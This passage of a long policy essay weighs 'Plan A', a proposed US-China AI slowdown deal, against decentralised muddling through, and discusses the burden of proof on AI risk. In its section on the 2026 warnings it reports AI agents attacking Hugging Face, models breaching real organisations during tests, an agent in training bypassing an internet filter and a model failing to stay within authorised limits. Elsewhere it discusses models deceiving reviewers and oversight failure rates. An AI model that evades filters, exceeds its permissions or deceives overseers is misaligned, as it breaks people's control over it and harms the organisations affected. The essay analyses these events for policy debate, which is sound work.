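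These are one person's guesses, and they are more optimistic than Kokotajlo's. On these figures, slowing down adds 30 percentage points and managing the slowdown well adds another 45. More than half of the expected benefit therefore depends on officials making good technical judgements year after year, which people who raise the knowledge objection doubt they can do. The same author accepts that if a slowdown comes too early or governments manage it badly, it could leave the world worse off than no slowdown.

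Governments also can't keep revising their plans indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer delay would also leave people exposed to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Officials would therefore have to weigh the value of finding more errors against the chance that the AI agreement would end first.

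### Reversal by destroying the chips

Plan A would undo its own effects through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips could also require regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own exposed data centres as it left, so that the other couldn't seize them. Both would then rely on a smaller reserve of "cold storage" computing, split between them in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

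In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that governments would carry this out. They would have to detect a violation almost at once, because a delay of even a few days could be fatal. They would also have to destroy the violator's data centres before it could defend them, and be willing to do so. He worries most about their willingness. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects a nuclear attack in return. By the same reasoning, fear of retaliation would deter both America and China from enforcing the deal. China, for example, would hesitate to destroy American data centres because America would then destroy China's.

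The country that had kept the agreement might lose more by enforcing it. In the plan's 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 percent. In cold storage, China has 8 percent and the United States has 80 percent. If China triggered the destruction, its computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but people could not stop the destruction if the systems wrongly detected a violation.

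He also argues from adaptive planning against the plan's preference for adding chips. Governments could instead freeze the supply of computing power and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the software turned out to be unsafe, they could add chips later. But if they built the chips first and then found that they couldn't reliably detect cheating, they would have to demolish valuable factories and data centres. Since nobody yet knows which route is safer, he would start with the one that is easier to reverse.

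*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends relying on chips because governments can guard them, whereas new algorithms leak to secret projects. Extra chips would also let regulators ban an efficient but risky method, such as training models to reason in a form that people can't read, because companies could use more computing power to reach the same capability safely. Davidson accepts that this is a large advantage and isn't sure which route is better. His argument still shows that Plan A is less reversible than it could be.

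### Scott's four rules

James Scott ended *Seeing Like a State* with four rules for making development planning less prone to disaster. Under these rules, planners should assume that they don't know what their interventions will do.

| Scott's rule | Where Plan A follows it | Where Plan A breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Take small steps | The ceiling on capabilities rises gradually | The deal that creates the ceiling is enormous |
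| Favour reversibility | Each side can destroy new computing power | No one can recall published algorithms, and people may be unable to take back powers they hand to AI |
| Plan for surprises | Outsiders see the research, and governments can extend the pause | Governments have no agreed way to settle disputes that the deal doesn't foresee |
| Plan for human inventiveness | Many companies and independent researchers can improve on one another's methods | Regulators ban some research, and people may also invent ways to cheat |

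Plan A does best on inventiveness. Scott wanted planners to assume that people who joined a project later would know things its designers didn't. Tanzania's officials ignored what farmers knew about their land. Under Plan A, research would be published, so a student in Nairobi could point out a flaw in a method from San Francisco, which is difficult now because of secrecy inside AI companies.

Supporters disagree about how well the plan would handle surprises. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote it, told readers that it was "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and transparency alone would achieve a good deal. Zvi, who quotes him, thinks the plan has some but not unlimited room to recover from failures. He also quotes Tyler John, who works on verification technology and wants more nimble plans. The race model gives a reason to side with the doubters,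 since transparency without an enforced ceiling could make a race more dangerous.

The plan does worst on the first rule. A worldwide stop to training, followed by a deal that lets a rival cripple much of the economy, is not a small step after which people can stand back and observe. Planners can reply that two countries can't test such a deal at one-tenth of its size, because a rival could race with the other nine-tenths. But this is an argument for breaking the rule, and the first step would still lack the protection that small steps offer.

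### Smaller first steps

Some proposals would begin more gradually. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the American government could require AI companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on serving outside customers. Officials could raise the share in stages as evidence of danger grew. At 100 percent, companies would have no computing power left to train new models, so the rule would amount to a pause. If the danger turned out to be exaggerated, officials could lower the share again without having to dismantle anything.

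In a guest post for Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describe another conditional approach. Governments would first decide at what point automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. Companies that passed that point would face incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into safety work or the spread of existing AI. Fist and Khan aren't certain that slowing AI down is worthwhile, so for now they want preparations that would be inexpensive or clearly beneficial even if the danger never appeared.

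Such steps satisfy Scott much better than the full deal does, and a decentralist could accept many of them. But they don't bind China, and they prepare for a larger decision without settling who will make it.

### Whether anyone acts at the threshold

Vitalik Buterin proposes agreeing on triggers in advance, so that people make that decision before the crisis. He says he can't tell whether superintelligence will arrive by about 2030 or AI will remain an ordinary technology. He would support something close to Plan A in the first case and oppose it in the second. His triggers let people postpone the choice without abandoning it. When the agreed period ends, the side that predicted events correctly has a stronger claim to be heard, because its opponents helped choose the test.

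Suppose a decentralist would lose 100 units of value in a slowdown and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the triggers will be met. Her expected loss from agreeing to the bargain is only 5 units. A planner who puts the chance at 80 percent expects to get the slowdown he wants, so the two can agree to the bargain without first settling how likely the triggers are to be met.

The euro area's history supports Zvi's doubt that anyone would honour such a deal. Its members had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of national income or face penalties. When France and Germany went over the limit, finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the penalty procedure against them. The breach was clear, but enforcement depended on governments that either faced the penalties themselves or might later need the same leniency.

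Automatic responses do somewhat better. In 2011 the US Congress passed a law that would cut spending across the board if a committee failed to agree on savings. Hardly anyone wanted this, but the committee failed and the cuts took effect in March 2013. Congress softened them nine months later. The automatic rule made inaction harder, but Congress was still free to change the law.

### Easy to revise, easy to abandon

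The same freedom causes a problem before any threshold is reached, because companies that expect officials to relax a rule have less reason to adapt to it. The Montreal Protocol mostly avoided this problem because governments kept making the rules stricter, which rewarded companies that invested early in substitutes. In March 1988, after a new scientific assessment, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

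Plan A's ceiling is meant to rise, which gives companies an incentive to stockpile for when it does. The AI Futures Project identifies this kind of weakness in its proposal on computing power, where companies could generate training data in advance and save it for later. A company that did so throughout a pause might advance very quickly once officials lifted the restriction, and the systems reviewers had studied would soon be out of date.

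Governments can make a restriction harder to loosen than to tighten only if they first agree on how they will make decisions. Decision-making is the least complete part of Plan A.

### Who settles a dispute

In July 2026 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argued that Plan A contains only half of a deal. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* credits 1a3orn, among other critics, with constructive objections. Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor one another's chips and could destroy them, but it barely covers how governments would decide what to allow. In the scenario, they ban a training method when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

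1a3orn thinks this omits the main thing an international agreement provides. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to let countries reach a different result from the one power alone would produce. Under Plan A, two governments that disagreed about a training run would have no option between arguing and destroying much of each other's economy. The evidence would also be less clear than in a nuclear crisis. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the warning about a dangerous AI system might come from experts who disagree.

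A member of the Plan A team replied that the designers had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and considered even a loosely structured deal a significant improvement on no deal. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would stop countries from joining. Leaders in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite danger from their greatest rival to avoid an uncertain one from AI, so they would want to know the rules beforehand.

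The objection is sound, but formal procedures can fail too. The World Trade Organization has been unable to decide appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The ozone treaty's voting rule would also be hard to copy. It works among nearly 200 countries, but two rivals can't outvote each other, and neither is likely to give a third country the deciding vote.

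A default could settle some disputes without a vote. If the ceiling stayed where it was until both governments agreed to raise it, either could stop the other from raising it by mistake. Suppose each government's reviewers wrongly clear 18 percent of real dangers and wrongly object to 20 percent of harmless proposals. In the earlier example, relying on one government's review would lead to an average loss of about 11.1, slightly more than under the fixed restriction. If both had to agree and their errors were independent, they would wrongly clear only about 3 percent of real dangers. They would block 36 percent of harmless proposals, but the average loss would fall to about 7.8.

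This default would not cover a system that governments had already allowed and that one of them now considered dangerous. A government could also withhold its agreement to win concessions on trade or Taiwan. And the reviewers' errors might not be independent, because under Plan A both sets of reviewers would study the same published research, often using similar AI systems. A model that deceived the American reviewers would probably deceive the Chinese reviewers too, and the second review would then add little protection.

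## The assumptions hidden in muddling through

Planners have to explain how two rival governments would settle a dispute over a dangerous AI system. Decentralists rarely face such questions, because they offer no plan to search for gaps. The planners' final reply is that declining to plan is also a choice with foreseeable results, and that muddling through ends well only if several unstated assumptions hold.

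### The default as a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that people can't just say "we'll muddle through" without describing how. He said anyone without a plan should write out what they expect to happen by default, as his group, the AI Futures Project, does for its own proposals. He suggested that *AI 2027*, the group's earlier forecast, might show what muddling through looks like. In that scenario, companies automate AI research in 2027, and the group expected the result to be extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

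According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo wants Plan A to serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters should ask where the policy leads and whether that is as good as the ending of Plan A. Scott Alexander also asks opponents what they expect the government to do once a crisis is obvious, and whether they would prefer that to Plan A. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the US government might take over the AI companies, because they are unpopular, a takeover is easy to explain to voters, and the country once went as far as banning alcohol. A decentralist who helped defeat Plan A could then end up with nationalisation instead of a free market.

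Krier distrusts scenarios. In a passage that *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces, he complains that a scenario fixes its assumptions early, so critics have to argue within them, and that its detail creates a false sense of coherence. A decentralist also can't script discoveries nobody has made, but he can still say what would have to be true for them to come in time. The AI Futures Project doesn't set out those conditions when it treats Krier's position as equivalent to the race ending in *AI 2027*, which depends on a forecast of rapid AI self-improvement that Krier questions.

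Zvi calls muddling through "a really dumb strategy", and adds that even people who intend to muddle through have good reason to work out their next options. He also accuses Plan A's critics of comparing it with a world where AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong.

### Where muddling through would end

Convergence Analysis uses "theory of victory", a term from warfare, to mean an endgame combined with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame must keep existential risk negligible and must not trap humanity in a future it would regret. The strategy must be plausible, set out what people should do, and work across a range of possible futures. It can be conditional, for example pursuing one endgame if AI advances quickly and another if it doesn't. Relying on luck, such as an unexpected technical barrier that stops AI from advancing, doesn't count because nobody can act on it.

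Muddling through, as Lindblom described it, has no endgame by design. Some decentralists do have one, called defensive acceleration, in which people develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones until defence is permanently ahead. Convergence Analysis discusses it as one of three possible endgames, along with a moratorium and an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled system or agency with the power to keep everyone safe. The main difficulties it sees with defensive acceleration are that companies often lack the incentive to favour defence and that it is hard to predict which inventions will help attackers.

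Vitalik Buterin supports this approach. Zvi quotes his list of priorities, which includes secure hardware, resistance to pandemics and formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what it should). Buterin considers them worthwhile whether or not superintelligence is near. Zvi agrees but doesn't think they would be enough against a superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons are the best historical case for doing without a theory of victory. Convergence Analysis recounts that soon after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its atomic monopoly to impose disarmament, even if that meant "one or two wars". Albert Einstein wanted a world government and thought the alternatives intolerable. Governments did neither and instead improvised with deterrence, hotlines and treaties. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

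Convergence Analysis replies that the danger remains, because deterrence works only while leaders behave rationally. It wants an endgame that would last for hundreds or thousands of years, on average, before failing. The record since 1945 can't show that deterrence meets this standard. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, deterrence would last only a century on average, but it would still have a 44 percent chance of lasting 81 years.

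### Five assumptions and the evidence for them

For muddling through to end well without luck, five things would normally have to be true.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is slow enough to follow | New rules and safety methods still fit the leading systems when they take effect | Developers have moved on to different kinds of system by then |
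| People can see failures and survive them | Developers find faults themselves, in testing and within days | Victims find them first, or developers find them months later |
| Companies and governments respond | They accept large costs after a warning and keep the new safeguards | They resume as before once attention fades or a rival catches up |
| Power stays dispersed | Several developers stay close together, and outsiders can check and restrain them | One developer pulls far ahead, or people leave most decisions to AI |
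| An acceptable resting point exists | Defence becomes cheaper relative to attack | Staying safe takes more effort every year |

Benchmarks suggest much faster AI progress than some measurements of real work do. Better evidence about failures would be especially valuable. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* considers what would change if someone could build a reliable early-warning system for loss of control. With such a system, governments could intervene enough to stay safe without giving up more of AI's benefits than necessary. They could also share the warnings freely, whereas the power to halt AI has to be concentrated in a regulator. The system would help planners, but it would help decentralists more, because they rely on people noticing trouble without an inspector in every data centre.

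Power could stop being dispersed without anyone seizing it. If nobody steers the transition, Zvi expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, even if no system tricks them, because those who refuse will lose to competitors who don't. But a reader of his post who helps companies adopt AI reports that liability, purchasing rules and unwritten knowledge slow every project down, and that companies need more people to install the models as they become more capable. People will keep their leverage for longer if that demand keeps growing as models improve, but Zvi's forecast becomes more likely if it suddenly falls.

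The hardest assumption to test is that a resting point exists. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* grants decentralists most of the other assumptions. It supposes that AI systems are fairly kind, that progress is smooth, that experiments on near-human systems carry over to slightly superhuman ones, and that defences stop early takeover attempts. Even so, the essayist guesses that most ordinary humans would die within roughly 10 to 80 years.

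The essay follows an argument by Robin Hanson. For most of history, populations grew until people lived close to subsistence. In the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, leaving a surplus for kindness and beauty. Competition among AI systems that copy themselves could quickly use up that surplus. The essayist admits being very uncertain about all this.

One commenter answers that AI systems may turn out to be aligned even if people never find a solution that justifies confidence in them beforehand. Muddling through would then end well, though Convergence Analysis would call it luck. The commenter who compared planning for AI with planning for the steam engine in 1712 supports muddling through, but would hesitate to say it makes a good outcome even likely.

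### An older dispute about small steps

Public administration scholars argued about similar assumptions in the 1960s. In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), Yehezkel Dror wrote that Lindblom's method works only under three conditions:

- Present policies produce broadly satisfactory results, so that small improvements are enough.
- The problems stay much the same.
- The means of dealing with them stay much the same.

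Dror gave military technology as one example of how the means available to policymakers change. When the technology changes, generals who adjust last year's policy a little at a time end up prepared for the previous war. Dror also worried that Lindblom had given officials who disliked change a respectable excuse for avoiding it.

AI partly meets the condition about results. Most customers are content with what AI does for them. Krier points out that people are now developing outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and structured safety arguments, though many thought this would never happen. The AI Futures Project would reply that an industry that expects to work out as it goes along how to control superintelligence is not producing satisfactory results, even if its customers are happy.

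Continuity is more doubtful. An AI system that cheats on a programming test and one that breaks into another company's computers present related problems, so people can learn about the second from the first. A system that understands its overseers well enough to deceive them for years would be a different problem. The means of dealing with these problems could change too. Developers now learn a lot from reading models' written reasoning, and much of that experience would be useless if they switched to systems that reason in a form nobody can read. Automated safety researchers could be a great help, but past policy offers little guidance on how far to trust them.

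Dror wanted officials in such cases to search harder for radically different options, using judgement and intuition as well as calculation. He did not recommend a blueprint. In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a more specific approach, which he compared to a weather satellite with two cameras. One takes in the whole sky in little detail, and the other looks closely at whatever the first picks out. He thought governments should similarly review their overall direction from time to time and make small adjustments in between. Etzioni argued that Congress's yearly votes on the space budget looked like muddling through but followed from its fundamental decision in 1958 to create NASA.

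On Etzioni's view, letting AI systems take over AI research would be a fundamental decision. But companies can reach that point by handing over one task at a time, without any government, or even any board of directors, deciding to do so.

In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied to his critics that many small changes in quick succession can transform a policy faster than an occasional large one. For example, a government that cut a limit on computing power by 10 percent every month would reduce it to 28 percent of its original level within a year, while another government might spend the same year negotiating a single 50 percent cut. Lindblom blamed slow progress in the United States on the many groups with a veto, and thought large reforms would run into the same vetoes.

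Lindblom conceded that ordinary bargaining seldom addresses some grand questions, such as the power of large corporations, because business has so much influence over what people think worth questioning. He also conceded that comparing small changes isn't enough, and that people also need speculative, sometimes utopian, thinking about possible futures. A government could use Plan A for that purpose without adopting it.

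### The warnings of 2026

Events in 2026 partly test whether people see failures and respond to them. The record on visibility is uneven. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face that ended on July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Ten days after that finding, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). People survived all these failures, but the public didn't learn of some of them for months.

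Companies did respond. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. About 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition, which he found very encouraging.

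The problem continued after the pauses. On September 20, less than a month after the large run resumed, an agent in training at OpenAI got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, from the Press Trust of India (September 2026), reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models. A week later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, from Reuters (September 2026), reported that the company had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

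A decentralist can point out that the responses grew stronger. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for a fixed period, and in September it paused more of it indefinitely and abandoned a release. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it also acted before the public had used the model. Planners can answer that most of the measures followed an incident instead of preventing it, and that each company decided for itself when to resume.

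Rivals were also free to carry on. Two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, though it restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026).

The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors could still make failures more visible, which would support one of the decentralists' weaker assumptions. The accord gives much less reason to think that companies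 would accept a long and expensive pause while a competitor kept going.

### Multiplying the assumptions

If each of the five assumptions has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8^5). Muddling through therefore looks much riskier than it would if it depended on only one of them, but the calculation needs two corrections.

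The assumptions are not really independent, because slow progress would make most of the others more likely. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of a favourable world in which each assumption holds with probability 0.95, and a 30 percent chance of an unfavourable one in which each holds with probability 0.45. Each assumption still has an overall chance of 80 percent, but the chance that all five hold rises to 55 percent:

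0.7 × 0.95^5 + 0.3 × 0.45^5 = 0.55

A good outcome may be possible even when an assumption fails. If the five assumptions are independent and things still turn out well in 30 percent of the cases where at least one is false, the total chance of a good outcome is 53 percent.

Decentralists stress this second correction. A dispersed process can start without anyone agreeing on a list of assumptions, and it can succeed for reasons nobody foresaw. Katalin Karikó's university demoted her in 1995 after she failed to win grants for her research on messenger RNA. She carried on, and in 2020 her work became the basis of vaccines against a disease that hadn't existed when she began. Similarly, one laboratory can prepare for fast progress in AI and another for slow progress. But a dispersed process can also fail for reasons nobody foresaw, and if a single laboratory's failure can be fatal to everyone,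 the others' correct guesses won't help.

The same arithmetic applies to Plan A. Political leaders must believe that superintelligence is near and that a deal with China is the answer, which the reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement counted among its unstated assumptions. Washington must then adopt the plan, Beijing must agree, inspectors must catch cheating, and the deal must last. Regulators must judge well, researchers must solve the safety problem in time, and the AI systems must behave after the handover. If these eight assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold about 17 percent of the time.

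The planners' own figures are lower. According to Friedman, their individual estimates of the chance that Plan A happens range from 3 to 15 percent. They also estimate a 48 percent risk that the deal would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. This implies a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the deal and it lasts a decade without serious damage.

Marius Hobbhahn, whom Zvi quotes, first thought Plan A required too many unlikely things to go right. He then attributed this to the difficulty of the problem rather than to a bad plan. Zvi adds that any future described in detail, including the one that actually happens, contains some unlikely events.

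A low chance of adoption is also different from a low chance of success after adoption. Someone deciding whether to support Plan A should ask how much better the world would be with it, and whether pushing for it might produce a harmful imitation. Muddling through has the advantage that no one has to adopt it.

### Plan A as the best case for muddling through

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* uses Krier's argument to support Plan A. It claims that Plan A is the most plausible way for muddling through to turn out well for humanity, because people would have ten years instead of a few months to work out safety as they go.

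This claim depends partly on how muddling through is defined. Lindblom's officials muddled through without a large founding decision, whereas Plan A begins with one. Plan A is closer to Etzioni's mixed scanning, because it makes a change of direction and then years of small corrections. Alexander says the planners would recommend going faster or slower if the evidence in the 2030s called for it.

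Parts of the founding decision would be permanent. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario favours plans that people can amend later, and sees a drawback in total research transparency because nobody can take back what companies have published. A member of the Plan A team told another critic that full transparency was not essential and a weaker version could work. Starting with the weaker version would bring Plan A closer to muddling through.

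The rest of the claim depends on how much time people need. Zvi agrees with a critic that Plan A is justified only if alignment is hard enough to require it and easy enough to solve before the deal falls apart. Suppose the necessary work with near-human systems could take anything from a month to a century, with each doubling of time in that range equally likely to contain the true figure.

| Time available | Chance that it is enough |
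|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% |
| 5 years | 58% |
| 10 years | 68% |

If companies would otherwise have six months, Plan A's ten years add 42 percentage points. A deal that lasted only five years would add 32, provided its collapse didn't start a faster race. On these assumptions, the planners are right that trial and error has its best chance under their plan. But someone who shares Krier's doubts about rapid self-improvement might expect companies to have five years anyway. Plan A would then add only 10 points, and a few mistakes in a deal of that size could cancel them.

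## Who has to prove what

Nobody can yet show whether companies would have six months or five years to make near-human AI systems safe. When the evidence can't settle a question, the burden of proof determines which side loses. A criminal court that is unsure acquits the defendant, while a drug regulator that is unsure keeps the drug off the market. The rules differ because the worst mistake a court can make is to convict an innocent person, and the worst a regulator can make is to let patients be poisoned.

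### Three burdens

In the dispute over AI plans, there are three things someone might have to prove:

| Claim | Who has to prove it | Result if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is dangerous | Planners | Companies keep building |
| A particular system is safe | Developers | Companies stop building |
| A plan will not do more harm than it prevents | Planners | Governments reject the plan |

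Nobody can yet prove that superintelligence is dangerous or that it is safe, so each camp can win the argument by choosing which claim to assume by default. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football". One side treats the risk as zero until someone demonstrates it, and the other treats AI as dangerous until someone shows it is safe.

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball argued this way when they debated a ban on superintelligence in November 2025. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark starts with the second claim. He wants AI companies to have to satisfy independent experts that their products are safe enough, as companies that sell medicines or aircraft already do. Ball starts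 with the third, arguing that every top-down system of regulation carries a "high burden of proof".

Each side also complains that the other demands the impossible. Ball said no company can prove a negative, such as that its system will never cause a disaster. Ramez Naam, the critic of Plan A, says he would need to see a believable model of runaway AI progress before changing his mind. Zvi replies that many good models exist and that, in his experience, people who ask for one keep changing what they would accept.

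### Putting the burden on developers

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when the stakes are high enough, people should give a bad prognosis priority over a good one. He observed that modern technology makes large changes quickly, whereas evolution makes many small ones and can survive its errors. He thought people could sometimes gamble with their own or other people's interests, but never with the existence of humanity. His one exception was that leaders may risk everything to avert the greatest evil, though not to improve a tolerable life.

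By this standard, a company may not risk human extinction to cure cancer sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo gives Plan A itself a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, so Jonas could accept it only if there were no safer course. Jonas never specified how likely a bad prognosis must be before it counts, which is a serious gap because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost anything.

The precautionary principle turned similar ideas into policy. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

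In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, applied this stronger version to AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. Only the first condition concerns proof. Even if every scientist agreed that a system was safe, the prohibition would remain without strong public support.

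DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* objects that neither condition has a clear threshold, so the prohibition would in effect be permanent. Ball also doubts that legislators could define superintelligence. He expects a future model, perhaps GPT-7, to surpass people at mathematics, law and programming without being especially dangerous, and fears that any workable definition would ban it. Because researchers have to build much of a system to learn whether it is safe, a ban would need an exception for some approved group, which would then have a monopoly.

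Tegmark answered that the law needn't mention superintelligence. It could list outcomes that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system rather than a ban. Licensing avoids having to define superintelligence but brings back the difficulty of judging each system separately.

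Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve it. She had no proof that it harmed babies in the womb, but she could refuse because the company had not shown that it was safe. This history supports Tegmark better than his incorrect claim that the drug left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs.

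AI developers could meet such a burden with the structured arguments known as safety cases. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The system might be able to cause one, but controls such as monitoring would stop it.
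- The system could get around the controls, but it is trustworthy and wouldn't try.
- Other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The arguments become harder to support as systems become more capable. Tests can show fairly well that a weak system cannot do something, but a capable system could fake trustworthiness.

Safety cases have also failed for much simpler machines. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case BAE Systems had prepared for the aircraft was full of errors, and he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

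Tegmark also cited nuclear power, where companies have to calculate that a reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years. The world's commercial reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and at least five have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one every 4,000 years of operation. Many of these reactors are older than the standard, so the record doesn't refute it. But engineers can compare their calculations with experience, which nobody could do for the first superintelligence.

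### Putting the burden on planners

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence could delay medicines that would save millions of lives, and the monitoring it required could help a dictator. Someone who took precautions against all these dangers could neither build superintelligence nor ban it. Sunstein thought people found the principle helpful only because they looked at some risks and ignored others.

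He did accept a narrower version for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, it can be reasonable to rule out the worst one, as long as this doesn't cost too much or create an equally bad risk. Planners can use this version, but then they have to show that their plan creates no comparable risk.

For Ball, the comparable risk is tyranny. He most fears a state in which a small group controls the most powerful tools of violence and most people have little say over their lives. He thinks many forms of regulation, including licensing, make this outcome substantially more likely.

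Ball also thinks early rules preserve early mistakes. His example is the FDA, which tests drugs on large groups and looks at average results. This method assumes a disease is much the same in everyone. Researchers now know that two patients with the same cancer may need different treatments, but the organisations that run large trials have an interest in keeping the system. When Tegmark asked whether the FDA should close, Ball called for deep reform but accepted that the country needs something like it.

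A general presumption against coercion also favours his side. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that liberty should be the norm and that coercion always needs a special justification. Under this presumption, a government has to justify stopping a researcher, who doesn't have to justify carrying on. But Feinberg accepted that preventing harm to others is a good reason for coercion. A company that risks everyone's lives does so without their agreement, so the presumption protects it only until the government shows that the risk is real.

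The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok wants governments to show more than that. Zvi quotes him as saying that nobody should give up property rights and hand power to new institutions without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". He asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's Claude Mythos safe. His standard is too high for some dangers, since a doctor may have to isolate a patient with an unknown infection before anyone finds a cure. But he is right that a delay helps only if people can use the time.

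Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not limit people's freedom because of estimates of the danger from AI. They considered three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers count similar events in the past, but AI has never driven a species like ours extinct. Astronomers can work out the odds of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to rely on a forecaster's personal judgement, which nobody can check for an event this unusual.

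The Tegmark-Ball debate supports their criticism. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* reports that he later said he made up the figure on the spot because he considers the whole concept unserious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if companies remain free to release superintelligence. He said that in his own research, a leading control method failed 92 percent of the time even under the most optimistic assumptions.

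The published paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), gives a wider range. It uses games between AI systems to estimate how often weaker systems could successfully oversee a considerably stronger one. For one such gap in ability, oversight failed 48 percent of the time in a debate and 91 percent in a war game. Much more would be needed to get from these results to a probability that humanity will lose control of its future.

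### When nobody knows

An unreliable estimate doesn't make a risk small. Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* names the mistake of concluding that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. Alexander was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that AI's future was radically uncertain, that any particular outcome was a distant possibility, and that people should go ahead. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a huge alien starship approaching Earth, and argued that not knowing what the aliens wanted would be no reason to relax.

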